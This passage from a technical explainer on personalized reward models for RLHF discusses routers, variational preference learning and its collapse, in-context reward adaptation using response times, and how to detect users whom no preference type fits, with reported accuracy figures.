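The contexts were also unusually helpful to the router. HelpSteer2 has one fixed sentence per attribute, so the router received only five different descriptions. RPR's contexts vary with the prompt, but they state the criterion outright. Real users are often vaguer, and Shen and colleagues name implicit intent as an open problem.

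A developer can combine the two kinds of evidence by replacing wₖ in the responsibility formula with the router's output. The estimate for a new user then starts from what they have said and shifts as they make choices.

### Inferring a reward without types

Variational preference learning (VPL), from Poddar and colleagues, replaces the type with a continuous vector z. An encoder reads a user's labeled pairs and produces a normal distribution over z. The reward model takes z as an input alongside the response. Training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood, as EM does, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of z close to a fixed prior. The encoder replaces the E-step and learns to approximate the posterior instead of computing it from the rewards. Placing a new user therefore takes one run of the encoder and no retraining.

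The main language test used simulated users who preferred either the more helpful or the more honest of two responses. With GPT-2, VPL's accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With Llama 2 7B, it was 76.4% compared with 47.2%, from one run. With four kinds of user, VPL's accuracy with GPT-2 fell to 61.5%, compared with 53.5% for a single reward model.

These gains provide little evidence about whether z should be continuous, because the simulated users came in two or four discrete types. Poddar and colleagues also removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a single reward had almost nothing to learn in the two-user test. They compared VPL with single and distributional rewards but not with a K-type mixture.

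VPL has its own form of collapse, in which the reward model ignores z and predicts the same choices for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) attributes this to noisy feedback, which makes z unreliable, and to a reward model that can fit much of the data from the text alone. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, counters the collapse by reversing a user's answers and training the encoder to reverse the mean of z. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), VPL's encoder failed numerically in two simulated control tasks, and the paper's alternatives predicted unseen users' choices more accurately.

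*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) drops the separate encoder. A transformer receives a person's earlier comparisons as part of its input and predicts the next one without changing its parameters. In the paper's theory, each person has a linear reward θ · φ on known features, and the transformer has a single simplified attention layer.

With choices alone, that layer's only information about a person is the average of their feature differences, signed by which response they chose. This average is a nonlinear function of θ, and no fixed linear map can recover θ from it for every person, so the predictions for some people stay wrong even with unlimited examples. Ordinary logistic regression, however, can recover θ from enough varied choices by one person, because how consistently they choose shows how strongly they care. The theorem from Sun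 and colleagues therefore doesn't support their broader conclusion that adapting to unseen people from choices alone is impossible, even for expressive transformers.

The proposed remedy is to record how long people take to decide. In a standard model of decision-making, strong preferences produce fast choices, and the average choice (coded +1 or −1) divided by the average response time equals twice the difference in reward. This ratio is linear in θ, so the simple layer can use it. But the averages are taken over several people who share the same reward and answer the same questions, so the developer must already have the grouping that a mixture is supposed to provide.

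The experiments trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on numerical features, not on responses from language models. One experiment used simulated people, and the other used 42 participants' choices between pairs of foods, with 16 earlier choices as input.

| Accuracy | Types seen in training | New type |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated, with response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
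| Food, choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
| Food, with response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Using response times nearly closed the gap for new types in both experiments. However, most preference datasets don't record them, and the time someone takes to compare two long answers probably depends more on reading speed than on strength of preference.

### Users who fit none of the types

Responsibilities always add up to 1, so the formula places everyone, including people whom none of the rewards describe. A high responsibility therefore doesn't show how well a type fits. Suppose the best type gives a person's choices a geometric mean probability of 0.45, and the next best 0.43. Both are worse than guessing, but after 100 choices the first type is still 94 times as likely as the second, and with equal weights its responsibility is 0.99.

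To check whether a type fits a user, a developer can compare the user's average log probability under that type with log 0.5, the value for guessing, and with the values that the type's existing members get on held-out choices. A simple way to automate this check is to add the pooled reward to the formula as one more option with a small weight. If the pooled reward gives the choices of the person above an average probability of 0.55, its likelihood is 7.4 times that of their best type after ten choices, but only 1.8 times after three. A few labels will seldom reveal a poor fit, so a new user's weights should start close to the population's.

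A user whose tastes lie between two types may be better served by a weighted sum of rewards, which LoRe fits from a few comparisons. A user unlike all of the types should get the pooled reward until there is enough data to do better. If there are many such users, the developer can fit a sixth type to their choices. With a frozen backbone, this requires one new head or adapter and leaves the scores of the other five types unchanged.
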